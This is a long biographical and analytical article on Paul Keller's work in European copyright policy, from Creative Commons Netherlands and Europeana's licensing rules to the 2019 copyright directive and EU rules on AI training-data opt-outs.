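# Paul Keller: a career in European copyright, open knowledge and AI policy

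## Kennisland, Creative Commons Netherlands and Europeana's licensing rules

Paul Keller (born 1974) is a political scientist in Amsterdam who works on copyright policy and public access to knowledge and culture. He co-founded the think tank Open Future, where he is Director of Policy, and is President of Communia, an association for the public domain. He previously worked at Waag and Kennisland, also in Amsterdam. During that time he negotiated with the body that collects royalties for Dutch composers and helped write the rules under which European museums, libraries and archives share their digitised collections.

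His main posts:

- 2003–2007: head of the Public Research programme at Waag
- 2005 or earlier to 2018: public project lead of Creative Commons Netherlands
- 2007–2018: Kennisland, at various times as vice-chair, chair and director
- 2009–2013: Creative Commons' liaison with collecting societies
- since 2009: Communia, as a founding member and now President
- 2013–2018: member of the board of Creative Commons
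- 2014–2019: co-chair of the working group behind rightsstatements.org, then chair of its consortium
- at present: Director of Policy at Open Future, and research fellow at the Institute for Information Law (IViR) of the University of Amsterdam

Most of these dates come from biographies published by Keller's own organisations, which disagree about Creative Commons Netherlands. Open Future's *Paul Keller* states that he founded the Dutch project in 2005 and was its public lead until 2018. *P. Keller*, from his university institute, IViR, calls him one of the founders and dates the start of his term to 2007. Keller held the role by January 2005, when he signed *einladung zum europaeischen cc treffen in amsterdam* (Keller, 2005), an email inviting German colleagues to a meeting, as public project lead. The later date may reflect his move from Waag to Kennisland. "Founded" also needs qualification,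 because the Dutch licences were already available on 18 June 2004, and Creative Commons' *CC-Netherlands* (2004) credits them to IViR and to a joint project of Kennisland and Waag.

### Copyright, licences and collective management

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive control over copying it, adapting it and making it available to the public. In EU law, a work is original if it is the author's own intellectual creation, which takes some creativity and not just effort. Protection usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Authors often transfer their copyright, so the rightholder may be a publisher or a record label. Performers and record producers have "neighbouring" rights in a recording, which are separate from the composer's copyright in the song.

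Exceptions limit this control by allowing uses such as quotation, parody, teaching and some kinds of research without the rightholder's permission. The public domain consists of works whose copyright has expired and material that copyright never protected, such as facts, ideas and statutes.

Creative Commons, a non-profit that the American law professor Lawrence Lessig founded in 2001, publishes six licences for rightholders who want something between full control and none. Each lets anyone copy and share a work if they name the author. Some add that the use must be non-commercial, that nobody may distribute altered versions, or that altered versions must carry the same licence. Only the rightholder, or someone acting with their authority, can grant a licence, and the rightholder cannot withdraw it later.

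That last condition caused problems in music. A songwriter cannot negotiate with every radio station and café that plays a song, so a collective management organisation, or collecting society, does it for thousands of songwriters. It licenses the users, monitors what they play, collects the money and pays it out. *Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) justifies this system in its recitals on the ground that rightholders could not control or enforce such uses themselves.

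### From Waag to Kennisland

Keller earned a master's degree in comparative political science at the University of Amsterdam in 2002 and joined Waag, a media institute, the same year, according to Monoskop's wiki entry *Paul Keller*. From 2003 he led a programme there on the legal and social aspects of the network society. In 2007 he moved to Kennisland, a think tank on the knowledge economy.

Kennisland's retrospective *Time to move on* traces the organisation's interest in copyright to Digital Pioneers, a programme that helped small civil-society groups start technology projects from 2002 to 2010. Kennisland's staff saw that much of what the new technology made possible conflicted with copyright law. In 2003 Kennisland and Waag therefore set up a project on open-source software and open content, and Creative Commons Netherlands grew out of it, with IViR as the legal partner. The Dutch project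 trained people to use the licences and studied what sectors such as music, heritage, education and broadcasting needed from them. Keller's work on it led to a seat on the board of the parent organisation, Creative Commons, which named him in December 2013 as one of four new members from its national affiliates (Creative Commons, 2013).

### The Buma/Stemra pilot

In the January 2005 invitation, Keller listed the practices of collecting societies among the obstacles shared by Creative Commons projects across Europe. Under the membership contract of Buma/Stemra, the Dutch organisation for composers, lyricists and music publishers, composers assigned it all rights in all their works exclusively. They could then no longer license even a single song for free download. Keller and Zondervan (2010), in *Evaluation of the Creative Commons Buma/Stemra pilot*, add that organisations elsewhere in Europe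 worked the same way. In the United States, collecting societies may not demand exclusive assignments, so songwriters can be members and still use Creative Commons licences.

When the Dutch project first raised this in autumn 2004, Buma/Stemra replied that the system was working as it should. Musicians continued to complain, and after a public discussion in November 2005 the two sides began meeting about every three months. On 23 August 2007 they launched a one-year pilot, and they later extended it three times. Keller (2007), in *Dutch Collecting Societies Welcome CC*, presented it as the first such collaboration in any country.

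Under the arrangement, Buma/Stemra licensed the non-commercial rights in a song back to the member, who could then publish it under one of the three Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use. Buma/Stemra continued to collect royalties for commercial uses. Members could not use the other three licences, because an organisation that exists to earn royalties would not let them give away commercial uses. To take part, a member first obtained permission from all other rightholders, such as a co-writer or publisher. The member then accepted extra conditions on Buma/Stemra's website, registered each song there, and generated a licence button showing listeners who managed the remaining rights.

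The two sides struggled longest over the meaning of "commercial". Creative Commons' own definition depends on whether a use is primarily meant for commercial advantage, which was too vague for deciding who should get an invoice. The two sides settled on a precise and very wide definition that covered every use by a for-profit institution, every use for payment or next to advertising, and music in cafés, shops, workplaces, churches and schools.

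By the end of 2009, only about 30 of some 18,000 members had registered works in the pilot, about 100 in total. The partners then surveyed musicians to find out why. Of the 3,520 people they approached, 524 answered, nearly all of them members. About 78% favoured more flexibility in general, and 25% said they were interested in the pilot itself. Keller and Zondervan treat the sample as representative, but with a 15% response rate it probably overstates interest, because people who care about a subject are more likely to respond.

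Their main explanation for the low uptake is that the pilot's definition of non-commercial use did not match musicians' own. The answers partly support this. About 76% would let a record company use a song on its website for free as promotion, which the pilot treated as commercial use because record companies seek profit. On advertising, however, the members' views were closer to Buma/Stemra's than to those of the pilot's critics, who wanted to allow use on blogs with a few small ads. Only 27% would let others embed their music for free beside advertisements. Two other findings may explain the low uptake as much as the definition does. Only 36% of respondents had heard of Creative Commons. A panel of musicians and experts also pointed out that Buma/Stemra did not act against members who used the licences in breach of contract, so members who wanted the licences had little reason to go through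 the procedure.

The pilot was more successful as a precedent. Keller became Creative Commons' liaison with collecting societies in 2009, and by January 2012, when the French society SACEM joined after years of refusal, Creative Commons (2012) counted four such pilots. In 2014 the EU's collective management directive gave rightholders a right to license non-commercial uses of their works themselves. *Implementation of the collecting societies directive* (2014), a message to the Creative Commons movement's European mailing list, noted that the directive does not mention Creative Commons by name. Each country therefore still had to work out what the right meant for these licences. It is not clear how far the pilots influenced the directive. The Dutch pilot is over, but BumaStemra still offers its members Creative Commons licences for non-commercial use, which they can request by email (*Other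 flexible management options*).

### Images for the Future and Europeana

In 2007 Kennisland also joined three national archives and museums in Images for the Future, which Kennisland describes as the largest digitisation project in Europe at the time. Keller coordinated the copyright side. By 2014 the partners had digitised some 2.5 million photographs, more than 110,000 hours of film and video and about 100,000 hours of sound recordings, but only a small percentage went online. The plan had assumed that rightholders would give permission in return for payment, but most did not, because the expected income never appeared.

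Kennisland concluded that a heritage institution could open up mainly public-domain works and the descriptions in its own catalogue, because these needed nobody's permission. For other works, it sought extended collective licensing, under which a collective management organisation can also license works by non-members. The Dutch government announced a law on this in 2015, but the plan stalled when the EU began its own copyright reform.

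Kennisland could apply the lesson on a larger scale at Europeana, an EU-funded portal that opened in 2008. By the end of 2011 it gave access to some 20 million books, pictures, films and other objects from over 1,500 institutions. The institutions keep their collections, while the portal gathers catalogue records and small previews and sends visitors to the institutions' own websites. Kennisland, IViR and the National Library of Luxembourg developed common rules for the portal. Work began in 2009, and Europeana published the rules in December 2011 as the Europeana Licensing Framework. The published text credits these organisations and no individuals, so the description of Keller as "one of the architects" rests on biographies such as Open Future's.

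In the framework, Europeana (2011) sets different rules for four layers: the physical object, the digital object made from it (such as a scan), the preview, and the metadata (title, author, date, description and similar data).

The same licensing rule applies to all metadata. Each institution signs a Data Exchange Agreement, and since July 2012 Europeana has published the metadata it receives under CC0, a Creative Commons tool by which a rightholder gives up all rights. Some countries do not let people waive copyright completely, so CC0 falls back on a licence without conditions and, where that is also invalid, on a promise not to exercise the rights. Anyone may then copy, merge and sell the data, so an app that combines records from forty museums does not have to satisfy forty sets of terms. Institutions still decide how much metadata to send beyond a few mandatory fields, and Europeana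 must name them as the source. Other users are asked to do the same in non-binding guidelines.

Europeana takes no rights in the digital objects. The rights holder still decides whether to allow reuse of a photograph that is in copyright. The institution must attach exactly one label from a fixed list to each object, and that label also applies to the preview. The 2011 list had twelve entries: the Public Domain Mark, CC0, the six Creative Commons licences, three versions of "rights reserved" and "unknown". Each label is a web address that software can read, so visitors can filter a search for objects they may reuse.

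### Why a scan should stay free

Under the framework, an institution must label its scan of a public domain work with the Public Domain Mark. The reasoning is in the Public Domain Charter, which Kennisland says it drafted for Europeana. (Kennisland dates it to 2009; the published text is dated April 2010.) Europeana (2010) starts from the idea that copyright is a temporary exception and the public domain is the normal state of knowledge. If a museum could claim a new right in each reproduction, the exception would never end, since most people can only reach the work through a reproduction. Taxpayers have usually paid for the collection as well. The current version, by Europeana (2025), adds an originality test, under which a reproduction earns copyright only if it is itself an intellectual creation, which a faithful scan is not meant to be.

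The objection is that digitisation is expensive, governments press museums to earn income, and companies have offered to pay for scanning in exchange for privileged access to the results. Europeana acknowledges this in the charter but maintains that exclusivity is the wrong solution. A museum may sell prints or build paid services on public-domain works, as long as others may do the same. This does not close the funding gap. The charter is also a policy statement that binds no institution, so it could not change anyone's legal position. The Data Exchange Agreement is a contract, but on this point it required only best efforts to supply correct rights information. A firm rule had to come from legislation, and the 2019 copyright directive addressed the issue.

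Suppose a museum owns a portrait by a painter who died in 1669. It has scanned the painting, and a curator has written the catalogue record.

1. The museum signs the Data Exchange Agreement and sends the record with a link to the scan. The title and date are facts that nobody owns. The curator's description may be original enough for copyright, so the museum gives up its rights in that text under CC0. If the record includes an essay by an outside scholar who has not agreed to this, the museum leaves the essay out.
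2. The museum checks the painting's status. Copyright has long expired (in fact it never existed for a work of that age), so the scan gets the Public Domain Mark. A Creative Commons licence would be wrong even if the museum wanted only to be named, because a licence presupposes a right.
3. Europeana displays the record, the preview and a public-domain badge, and the full scan stays on the museum's server. A publisher may print the scan on a book cover without asking or paying. Guidelines ask the publisher to credit the museum.

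If the portrait were instead by a painter who died in 1980, copyright would run until the end of 2050 and probably belong to the painter's heirs, since owning a canvas does not make the museum the rightholder. The museum would need their permission to put the scan online, but could still release the record under CC0. The 2011 labels fitted this case badly, because Europeana described "rights reserved" as a choice for institutions that hold the rights themselves.

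### Rightsstatements.org

The Digital Public Library of America (DPLA), which started in 2013 as an American counterpart to Europeana, needed labels too. In April 2014 the two set up the International Rights Statements Working Group under Keller and Emily Gore of the DPLA. Its *Recommendations for Standardized International Rights Statements* (2016) criticizes a "confusing proliferation of terms" and proposes a single vocabulary for use anywhere. The site rightsstatements.org opened on 14 April 2016 with eleven statements and now has twelve. Some, such as "In Copyright – Educational Use Permitted", are for works in copyright. Others are for works out of copyright that carry some other restriction, such as a contract with the company that paid for the scanning, and a third group is for unclear cases.

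Europeana's *Rights statements from RightsStatements.org* explains that a rights statement gives information but, unlike a licence, grants no permission. A museum can therefore apply one to a work whose rights belong to somebody else. The portrait of the painter who died in 1980 would now carry "In Copyright". Europeana accepts six of the statements alongside eight Creative Commons tools.

After a workshop with Indian libraries and museums in 2019, Keller and Greg Cram of the New York Public Library wrote on the project's blog that working out the copyright status of a work seemed a more urgent problem there than labelling it. By then Keller had handed over the chair of the consortium, which he had held for two years. The American non-profit Digital Scholar has run the project since April 2026. In the *August 2026 Community Update* (2026), the project's steering committee put off any substantive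 changes to the statements until it has new governance rules.

Keller left Kennisland after eleven and a half years, and the think tank stopped its copyright and heritage work at the end of 2018. In his farewell post, *New Horizons (leaving Kennisland)*, he wrote that his most important result was that large parts of the heritage sector had come to treat openness as the default. Kennisland's own figures from that time are more modest, with a little over twenty million freely licensed works among more than 58 million objects on Europeana. Keller also wrote that changing the policies of public institutions was not enough while the law remained "stacked against them". For about six years, he had been putting more and more of his time into changing the law.

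## Communia and the 2019 copyright directive

Licences and labels could not open up works whose rightholders were missing or unwilling, so Keller also worked to change the law, partly through Communia. He lobbied in The Hague and Brussels while at Kennisland and coordinated the Europeana network's lobbying from 2013, according to a biography from those years.

### Communia

Communia began in September 2007 as a research network on the public domain in the digital age, funded by the European Commission and coordinated by the Politecnico di Torino. The digital rights organisation EDRi (2007) reported 36 members from 21 countries at the start, and membership had passed 50 when the funding ended in February 2011. The members then set up an association to continue the work. Dulong (2011), in *Digital Assembly*, invited colleagues to its launch in a Brussels café on 16 June 2011. The Nexa Center,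 the Turin institute that had run the network, dates the association's incorporation under Belgian law to spring 2012. Open Future's biography lists Keller as a founding member of the association in 2009. The association did not exist then, so the date probably refers to his work in the network.

A working group of the network drafted the Public Domain Manifesto in 2009. The Manifesto's *About* page gives its publication date as 25 January 2010, although Communia's *About* page gives 2011. Open Future lists Keller as one of the Manifesto's authors. The Manifesto uses "public domain" in a wider sense than usual, covering both works without copyright and the uses that open licences and copyright exceptions permit. This helps explain why an association for the public domain later campaigned over quotation and parody, which mostly involve works in copyright.

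The association started with 14 policy recommendations, including sanctions for false claims to public-domain material and full copyright protection only for registered works (Ermert and New, 2011). Communia now has 20 recommendations and works mainly on EU law. Its money comes from the charitable fund Arcadia and from its members, who include activists, researchers and practitioners. In 2025 the members re-elected Keller as President (Communia, 2025). The vice-presidents are Maja Bogataj Jančič of the Intellectual Property Institute in Slovenia and Maria Drabczyk of the Polish organisation Centrum Cyfrowe.

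### The campaign

Keller directed Communia's and Europeana's advocacy on the copyright directive from 2015 to 2019. A directive requires every EU member state to bring its law into line with it by a deadline. The Commission presented its draft on 14 September 2016. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each adopted a position and negotiated a common text.

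Europeana spoke for heritage institutions and limited its lobbying to works no longer on sale, preservation copies, teaching, and text and data mining, while Communia also fought the new rules for online platforms. A board paper by Europeana (2017) lists 17 meetings with members of Parliament or their staff in three months, as well as meetings with three national delegations and the Commission's copyright unit. The Europeana network's council had approved the lobbying mandate by 29 votes with two abstentions.

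### Out-of-commerce works

An out-of-commerce work is one still in copyright that nobody sells through the usual channels. Examples include out-of-print books and works that were never for sale, such as political leaflets. Institutions cannot afford to trace every owner, so relatively little from the twentieth century is online.

The Commission proposed extended collective licensing, the system Kennisland had sought in the Netherlands. In *A better solution to making out of commerce works available online*, Keller (2016) objected that in most member states no collective licensing organisation existed for newsreels, leaflets or unpublished papers, so there was no licence to extend. He conceded that a general exception could harm rightholders in sectors where collective licensing already worked. He proposed using licences where they were available and an exception everywhere else. On 11 January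 2017 he presented this plan to 16 rightholder organisations in Brussels. Europeana recorded their first reaction as "almost universally negative".

Parliament added a fallback exception, which remained in Articles 8 to 11 of the final directive. An institution must first make a reasonable effort to check that a work is not on sale. If a sufficiently representative collective management organisation exists, the institution needs a licence from it; otherwise, it may put the work on a non-commercial website under the exception. Either way, details of the work must appear in a public EU database six months beforehand, and rightholders can withdraw their works at any time.

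Unlike Keller's proposal, the final wording makes the exception depend on whether a representative organisation exists, not on whether it offers a licence. An organisation therefore blocks the exception even if it refuses to license. Keller (2019) pointed this out in *What will the new EU copyright rules change* within weeks of the directive's publication and hoped that national talks between the parties would solve the problem.

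The directive's rules on out-of-commerce works have mostly not solved the problem of access to 20th century heritage. By 2026, institutions had registered 2.7 million works, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Out-of-commerce regime does not solve access to 20th century heritage*. Slovakia, the Netherlands and Czechia accounted for 92% of them, and 11 member states had registered none. About a third of registrations relied on the directive's copyright exception, and three quarters of those came from the Netherlands. Only 394 rightholders had opted out. In *The failure of Article 8 DSM*, Zeinstra (2025), who has negotiated licences for out-of-commerce works, calls the problem a "CMO veto", referring to collective management organisations. He reports talks of nearly four years in Germany and a flat refusal in Sweden. He also argues that most of the successes grew out of earlier national agreements.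 Europeana's network now wants the exception to apply whenever a collective management organisation fails to offer a suitable licence, which is closer to Keller's 2016 proposal than to the text that passed.

### Reproductions of public-domain art

Europeana's charter could not override national law, and several countries, including Germany and Spain, gave photographers a right in photographs that were not original. Museums there could control faithful pictures of centuries-old paintings, and German museums sued Wikipedia over some of these pictures.

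The Commission's draft did not address this. According to Communia's *Public Domain* page, members of Parliament from several parties proposed amendments, which a committee then weakened until they covered only copies made for preservation. The final negotiations produced a stronger rule, Article 14 of *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019). Once copyright in a work of visual art has expired, a reproduction of it has no copyright or related right unless it is itself an original creation. This made the charter's principle EU law for visual art. Keller called the article "one of the very few unambiguously good provisions" of the directive. It does not cover books or music, and a photograph of a sculpture usually still has copyright because the photographer chooses the angle and light.

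Article 14 also bars only restrictions based on copyright and related rights. Some states instead use their heritage laws to require permission, and often a fee, and in Italy such laws have led to court cases over faithful reproductions. In May 2026, the Commission opened a consultation as part of its review of the directive. In its *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026), Communia asks the EU to forbid restrictions on faithful reproductions whatever their legal basis, and to extend the rule beyond visual art.

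### Platform liability

Before the directive, a platform such as YouTube was generally not liable for an infringing upload until it learned of it, and then had to remove it. Record companies and other rightholders argued that this weakened their bargaining position. A platform could earn advertising money from uploaded music and, if it disliked the price of a licence, simply wait for removal requests. They called the resulting loss of income the "value gap". Article 17, which was Article 13 in the draft, changed the starting point:

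1. A platform that gives the public access to users' uploads is itself using the works, and so needs the rightholders' permission.
2. Without permission, it is liable for infringing uploads unless it can show that it made its best efforts to get permission.
3. It must also have made its best efforts to keep out specific works that rightholders have identified to it.
4. When a rightholder reports an infringing upload, it must remove it quickly and try to prevent its return.

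Under paragraph 7, these measures must not block lawful uploads, and users everywhere in the EU may rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Paragraph 9 gives users a complaint procedure.

On a large platform, only software can check every upload. Suppose a reviewer posts a ten-minute film review that includes forty seconds of the film. The software matches the clip to a digital fingerprint from the studio. The clip may well be a lawful quotation, but that depends on how the reviewer uses it, which the software cannot detect. The platform risks a lawsuit if it lets the clip through but only a complaint if it blocks it, so critics of the proposal expected platforms to block too much.

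In January 2017 Communia published a position paper against the proposed directive, *EU copyright should protect users' rights and prevent content filtering* (2017). In September, Communia (2017) still wanted the article on content filtering deleted and argued that there was no empirical evidence of the problem it was meant to solve. EDRi and 56 other groups made the same demand a month later, as CircleID's *Civil Society Groups Call for Deletion of Internet Filtering Provision* (2017) reported. Communia also asked for a new exception for non-commercial remixes by users.

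Parliament approved the directive without the deletion they had sought, by 348 votes to 274 on 26 March 2019, and the Council followed on 15 April with six governments against, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre. Germany attached a statement that it would try to avoid upload filters. Communia judged the reform negatively overall, despite its gains on heritage.

The dispute then moved to national laws and to the Commission's guidance on them. Communia wanted platforms to automatically block only obviously infringing uploads and to leave everything else online until a person had checked it. Rightholder groups replied that leaving "likely legitimate" uploads up in the meantime was incompatible with Article 17, as TorrentFreak's *EU's Article 17 Consultation Reinvigorates 'Upload Filter' Debate* reported. Much of this disagreement was about whether rightholders or uploaders should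 bear the harm caused by delay, since a new film can lose much of its value in the days an illegal copy stays online, and a blocked parody of the week's news is worth little by the time its uploader's complaint succeeds.

### The ruling in case C-401/19

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering duties, arguing that they violated freedom of expression. France, Spain and Portugal defended the duties, saying that any wrongful blocking would be temporary. The EU institutions relied instead on the safeguards in paragraph 7.

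On 26 April 2022 the Court upheld Article 17, largely for the institutions' reasons. It agreed with Poland that platforms would need automatic filters and that filtering before publication seriously restricts expression. However, platforms need only make their best efforts to keep infringing works out, whereas they must actually avoid blocking lawful uploads. They also do not have to block content if they would need an independent legal assessment to establish that it is illegal. The complaint procedure is an additional safeguard but is not enough on its own.

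Two days later, in *CJEU upholds Article 17* on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Keller and Felix Reda, who had negotiated the directive for the Greens in Parliament, argued that legislators must define what counts as an obvious infringement, because filters may not block lawful uploads and platforms need not judge legality. On that reading, countries that had merely copied Article 17 into national law had probably not done enough, though this is an inference, because the Court did not examine any national law. Keller had been less cautious on the day of the ruling, when he said in Communia's press release *Copyright Directive* (2022) that France, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy would have to start again, and recommended the German and Austrian laws as models.

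Keller and Reda argued in their article that only the German law still had a chance of meeting the Court's standard. It exempts short extracts from automatic blocking and lets users mark some longer ones as lawful, but they considered its 160-character threshold for text far too low, since the directive's full title is longer. Austria had similar rules but allowed parody only on the large platforms and let rightholders have "high-value" content blocked even where the infringement was not obvious.

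The IPKat (2022), an intellectual property blog, took nearly the opposite view of national laws, arguing that states should copy Article 17 as closely as possible because terms such as "best efforts" and "parody" are concepts of EU law and must mean the same in every country. That would avoid 27 different sets of thresholds, but platforms would have to decide which uploads were lawful until the courts settled the question.

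### Keller's assessment after five years

In *Article 17*, published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog in June 2024, Keller wrote that the filters had not killed the internet and that wrongful blocking was real but marginal. He relied mainly on YouTube's figures. In the second half of 2023, its Content ID system made 1.02 billion copyright claims, and users filed 94,343 appeals through a fast-track procedure for blocked videos. About 45% of the appeals failed, and from the rest Keller estimated that some 50,000 blocks were wrongful, or 0.005% of claims.

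That percentage understates the error rate for blocking. YouTube says more than 90% of claims concern who receives the advertising money and don't block anything. As a share of the remaining claims, the rate is at least ten times higher, about 0.05%, and it still omits users who never appealed. It remains small, though, and Keller acknowledged that the data were selective and came from one company.

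Keller still thought the fight had been worthwhile. Before the directive, only nine member states had fully implemented the exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. By 2024, 23 of the 26 states that had implemented the directive had done so. Legislators had never shown much interest in such a change by itself, but conceded it to get Article 17 passed. Communia's later survey of national laws was less favourable. Communia (2026) reported that several states protect parody only on the large platforms, and its legal director, Teresa Nobre, presented the results at an event that Keller moderated in May 2026. On the value gap, Keller found no public evidence that creators were earning more, and suspected that the effect had been limited at best.

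### Keller's influence on the text

Open Future's biography describes Keller as "instrumental in significantly improving" the provisions on the public domain, out-of-commerce works and platforms. The evidence for this is strongest on out-of-commerce works, because his 2017 slides propose a fallback exception that the Commission's draft lacked and Parliament later added. But he had allies in the library organisations that campaigned alongside Europeana, and Europeana's *Copyright reform* (2016) notes that Parliament had already called for an exception in a 2015 report. The hostile reaction of the 16 rightholder organisations confirms that he put the idea to its opponents, but this evidence also comes from Europeana's records and does not show that he persuaded legislators.

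Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive* traces Article 14 to Parliament's amendments, without singling out a lobbyist. The safeguards in Article 17 followed mass protests and pressure from dozens of organisations, so any one person's influence on them is hard to isolate. Keller's standing in the later debate is easier to document. He wrote or co-wrote three of the four most-read posts in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *What has happened with Article 17 in the past year* (2021), and NEMO, the network of European museum organisations, circulated his explainer on the directive to its members.

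## Open Future and the EU rules on AI training data

In 2020, the year after the copyright directive passed, Keller and Alek Tarkowski of Centrum Cyfrowe founded Open Future, a non-profit think tank under Dutch law. It launched publicly on 5 March 2021 with a four-year, €1 million grant from Arcadia, which also funds Communia (Open Future, 2021).

The two founders had already written a policy programme with Bloemen, *A Vision for a Shared Digital Europe* (Keller, Tarkowski and Bloemen, 2019). It proposed four principles for European digital policy: enabling self-determination, cultivating the commons, decentralising infrastructure and empowering public institutions. The programme grew out of a workshop with more than twenty civil society experts in October 2018. It went further than Keller's copyright work by also proposing that strong public institutions help shape the online environment.

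### The paradox of open

In *The Paradox of Open*, the essay that marked Open Future's launch, Keller and Tarkowski (2021) argued that openness both challenges and enables concentrations of power. An open licence gives everyone the same permission, but the companies with the most computing power and the most users can do the most with it.

The full essay on Open Future's website is partly self-criticism. Campaigners who had spent their careers fighting publishers and record companies saw the new platforms as allies, and paid little attention to the harm that unrestricted sharing could do. The founders still thought openness worked well where many people build a common resource, as with Wikipedia, and where outside rules require it, as with publicly funded research. They wanted the movement to protect its core ideas against abuse and Europe to build public alternatives to the platforms, but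 they did not say which uses of open material should be restricted.

James Boyle, an American law professor who has written widely on the public domain, replied with a parody in Open Future's *Misunderestimating openness*. He imagined free-speech campaigners who discover that the rich own the printing presses and so settle for "free-ish" speech. The parody suggests that unequal power is a poor reason to weaken a freedom. Open Future's founders stood by their thesis in *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023) but acknowledged that open activists disagreed about how to respond to imbalances of power. By then the question had become more practical, because AI companies were training commercial models on enormous amounts of freely accessible text and images.

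### What Articles 3 and 4 allow

Training a model involves copying works into a dataset and then into a computer's memory. Each copy needs the rightholder's permission unless an exception applies. The copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. They work as follows:

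1. Whoever makes the copies must have lawful access to the work, for example through a subscription or because the work is on the open web.
2. Under Article 3, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may then mine the work for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out, and a contract cannot take the right away.
3. Under Article 4, anyone else may mine the work for any purpose, including a commercial one, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use. For works online, an appropriate reservation is one that software can read.
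4. Both exceptions cover only copying and extraction. Anyone who wants to publish the collected works still needs permission.

If a newspaper has opted out, a company may not use an article it publishes on the open web, but a university may still use the same article for research.

In *Defining best practices for opting out of ML training* (2023), Keller and Zuzanna Warso, Open Future's research director, argued that these exceptions cover AI training because machine learning relies on correlations between features of the training data, which fits the directive's definition of mining. The Commission had taken the same position in March 2023. They defended the result as a fair compromise because rightholders who actively manage their works can exclude them, while everyone can use the great majority of works, which nobody manages. Japan allowed training without any opt-out, and the United States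 had no specific rule.

Keller and Warso's reading is also based on the assumption that a trained model does not contain copies of the works. They knew of research in which models had reproduced training material, but treated this memorisation as an edge case.

The main legal objection is based on the three-step test, a rule of international law that limits all copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably harm the rightholder. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the text and data mining exceptions must pass this test. The objection is strongest where a model's output competes with the works in its training data.

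Keller's best answer is Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive. That duty would make little sense if the mining exception did not cover training. This is good evidence of what legislators believed in 2024, but it does not settle how the three-step test applies to a particular model.

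### Article 3 and Public AI

Most of the debate about AI training concerns companies and Article 4. In *Article 3*, a post of 28 October on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Keller (2025) argued that public institutions had overlooked a stronger right of their own. Research organisations and libraries in countries such as the Netherlands and Norway were already building models, but uncertainty about copyright held them back.

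Keller divided the process into stages. Acquiring the data, preparing it and training the model involve only copying and extraction, so Article 3 covers them. Publishing the training dataset falls outside the exception, and the institution needs permission for any protected works in it. Releasing the model also falls outside the exception, but in Keller's view it needs no permission as long as the model contains none of the works. A national library could therefore train a model on everything it can lawfully access, including works whose rightholders have opted out, and release it under an open-source licence. It must do so as part of its public-interest research and may not commercialise the model itself. Keller asked the Commission to confirm this reading, which he thought required no new legislation.

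Keller relied partly on a legal opinion by the German law professor Malte Stieper, written for the German Library Association. Stieper concluded that libraries may build text collections for mining and may work with research institutions on specific projects. But his example was a model for analysing a library's own collection, and he limited the right to non-commercial research. Keller extended the opinion to a general-purpose model that anyone may download, which is a considerably larger step and open to dispute.

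Open licensing also raises a problem of fairness, because once a library releases a model under an open licence, a company can build a paid service on it and benefit from works that it could not have copied itself. This is another instance of the paradox of open. Keller's answer was to leave research free and collect money when companies deploy AI commercially. Open Future continued the campaign with *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), research whose stated aim is to help policymakers defend the scope of Article 3.

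### Making opt-outs work

The directive requires a machine-readable opt-out but prescribes no format. In 2019, many observers expected robots.txt to be used for this. A website's owner can use this file to ask crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away from some or all of the site. The convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary.

By September 2023, Keller and Warso had found several competing opt-out tools, but few developers that had promised to respect any of them. Spawning, a company founded by artists and engineers, said it had collected more than 1.4 billion opt-outs, mostly through partnerships with large platforms and rightholders. Stability AI had agreed to respect them in its next image generator. OpenAI let website owners block its crawler through robots.txt, but owners had to find and block every other company's crawler separately.

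The delay of up to eighteen months between the selection of training data and a model's release made matters worse. The image and text generators of summer 2022 used data that developers had chosen in early 2021, when few creators had heard of such systems. Removing one work's influence from a finished model is extremely difficult, so an opt-out mostly protects against future training.

Keller and Warso asked the Commission to publish a list of free, documented tools that count as valid ways to opt out. Rightholders would then know which tools to use, and developers would know which ones to check. In the longer term, an independent standard would replace the list. The proposal needed no change in the law, although a list alone would not make an unwilling developer comply.

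In *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, Keller (2024) addressed the AI Act's new duty and divided an opt-out into four parts: what the rightholder excludes, from which uses, by what technical means, and how the developer responds.

The choice of what to exclude matters because the same work can appear in several places. For example, a photographer might put a picture on her own website, a newspaper might publish it under licence, and a blogger might copy it from the newspaper.

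- **An opt-out attached to her website**, for example in robots.txt, keeps compliant crawlers away from her copy. They can still collect the picture from the newspaper and the blog unless those sites have similar rules. She cannot set rules there herself.
- **An opt-out inside the image file** travels with the picture to all three sites, but it disappears if one of them strips out the file's metadata, and she cannot easily add it to copies already in circulation.
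- **An opt-out in a registry** uses a code that software calculates from the picture itself. A developer calculates the same code for each image in its dataset and looks it up, so the opt-out can work for all three copies even without metadata. Somebody has to run the registry, and in 2024 nobody had tested the leading code, the International Standard Content Code, on datasets with billions of items.

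Keller recommended supporting both website-based and work-based methods. Website rules take little effort to set up and suit news pages, which change constantly, while codes and metadata suit photographs, music and e-books. The law does not settle whether an opt-out on one copy applies to every copy of the work or only to that one. The answer determines whether a developer that took the photographer's picture from the blog has broken the law.

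Keller proposed two standard opt-out signals, one covering all text and data mining and one covering only generative AI training. The narrower one matters because many rightholders want search engines to find their work, and search also relies on automated analysis. He also wanted developers to obey robots.txt rules for whole categories of crawlers, so that one instruction could block every crawler that collects data for generative AI.

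Keller took the idea of a shared vocabulary to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Its AI Preferences working group began in 2025, and Keller is co-author of the group's draft vocabulary with Martin Thomson of the browser maker Mozilla. A companion draft covers how to attach preferences to web content. The group defines how to express a preference but leaves its legal effect to legislators and courts.

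Registries also need protection against false claims, since someone could opt out a work that belongs to another person or to nobody. Keller and Warso suggested in 2023 that a register of public-domain and freely licensed works might help. Open Future is now working on such a register, an EU-funded prototype called CommonsDB, whose partners include Europeana.

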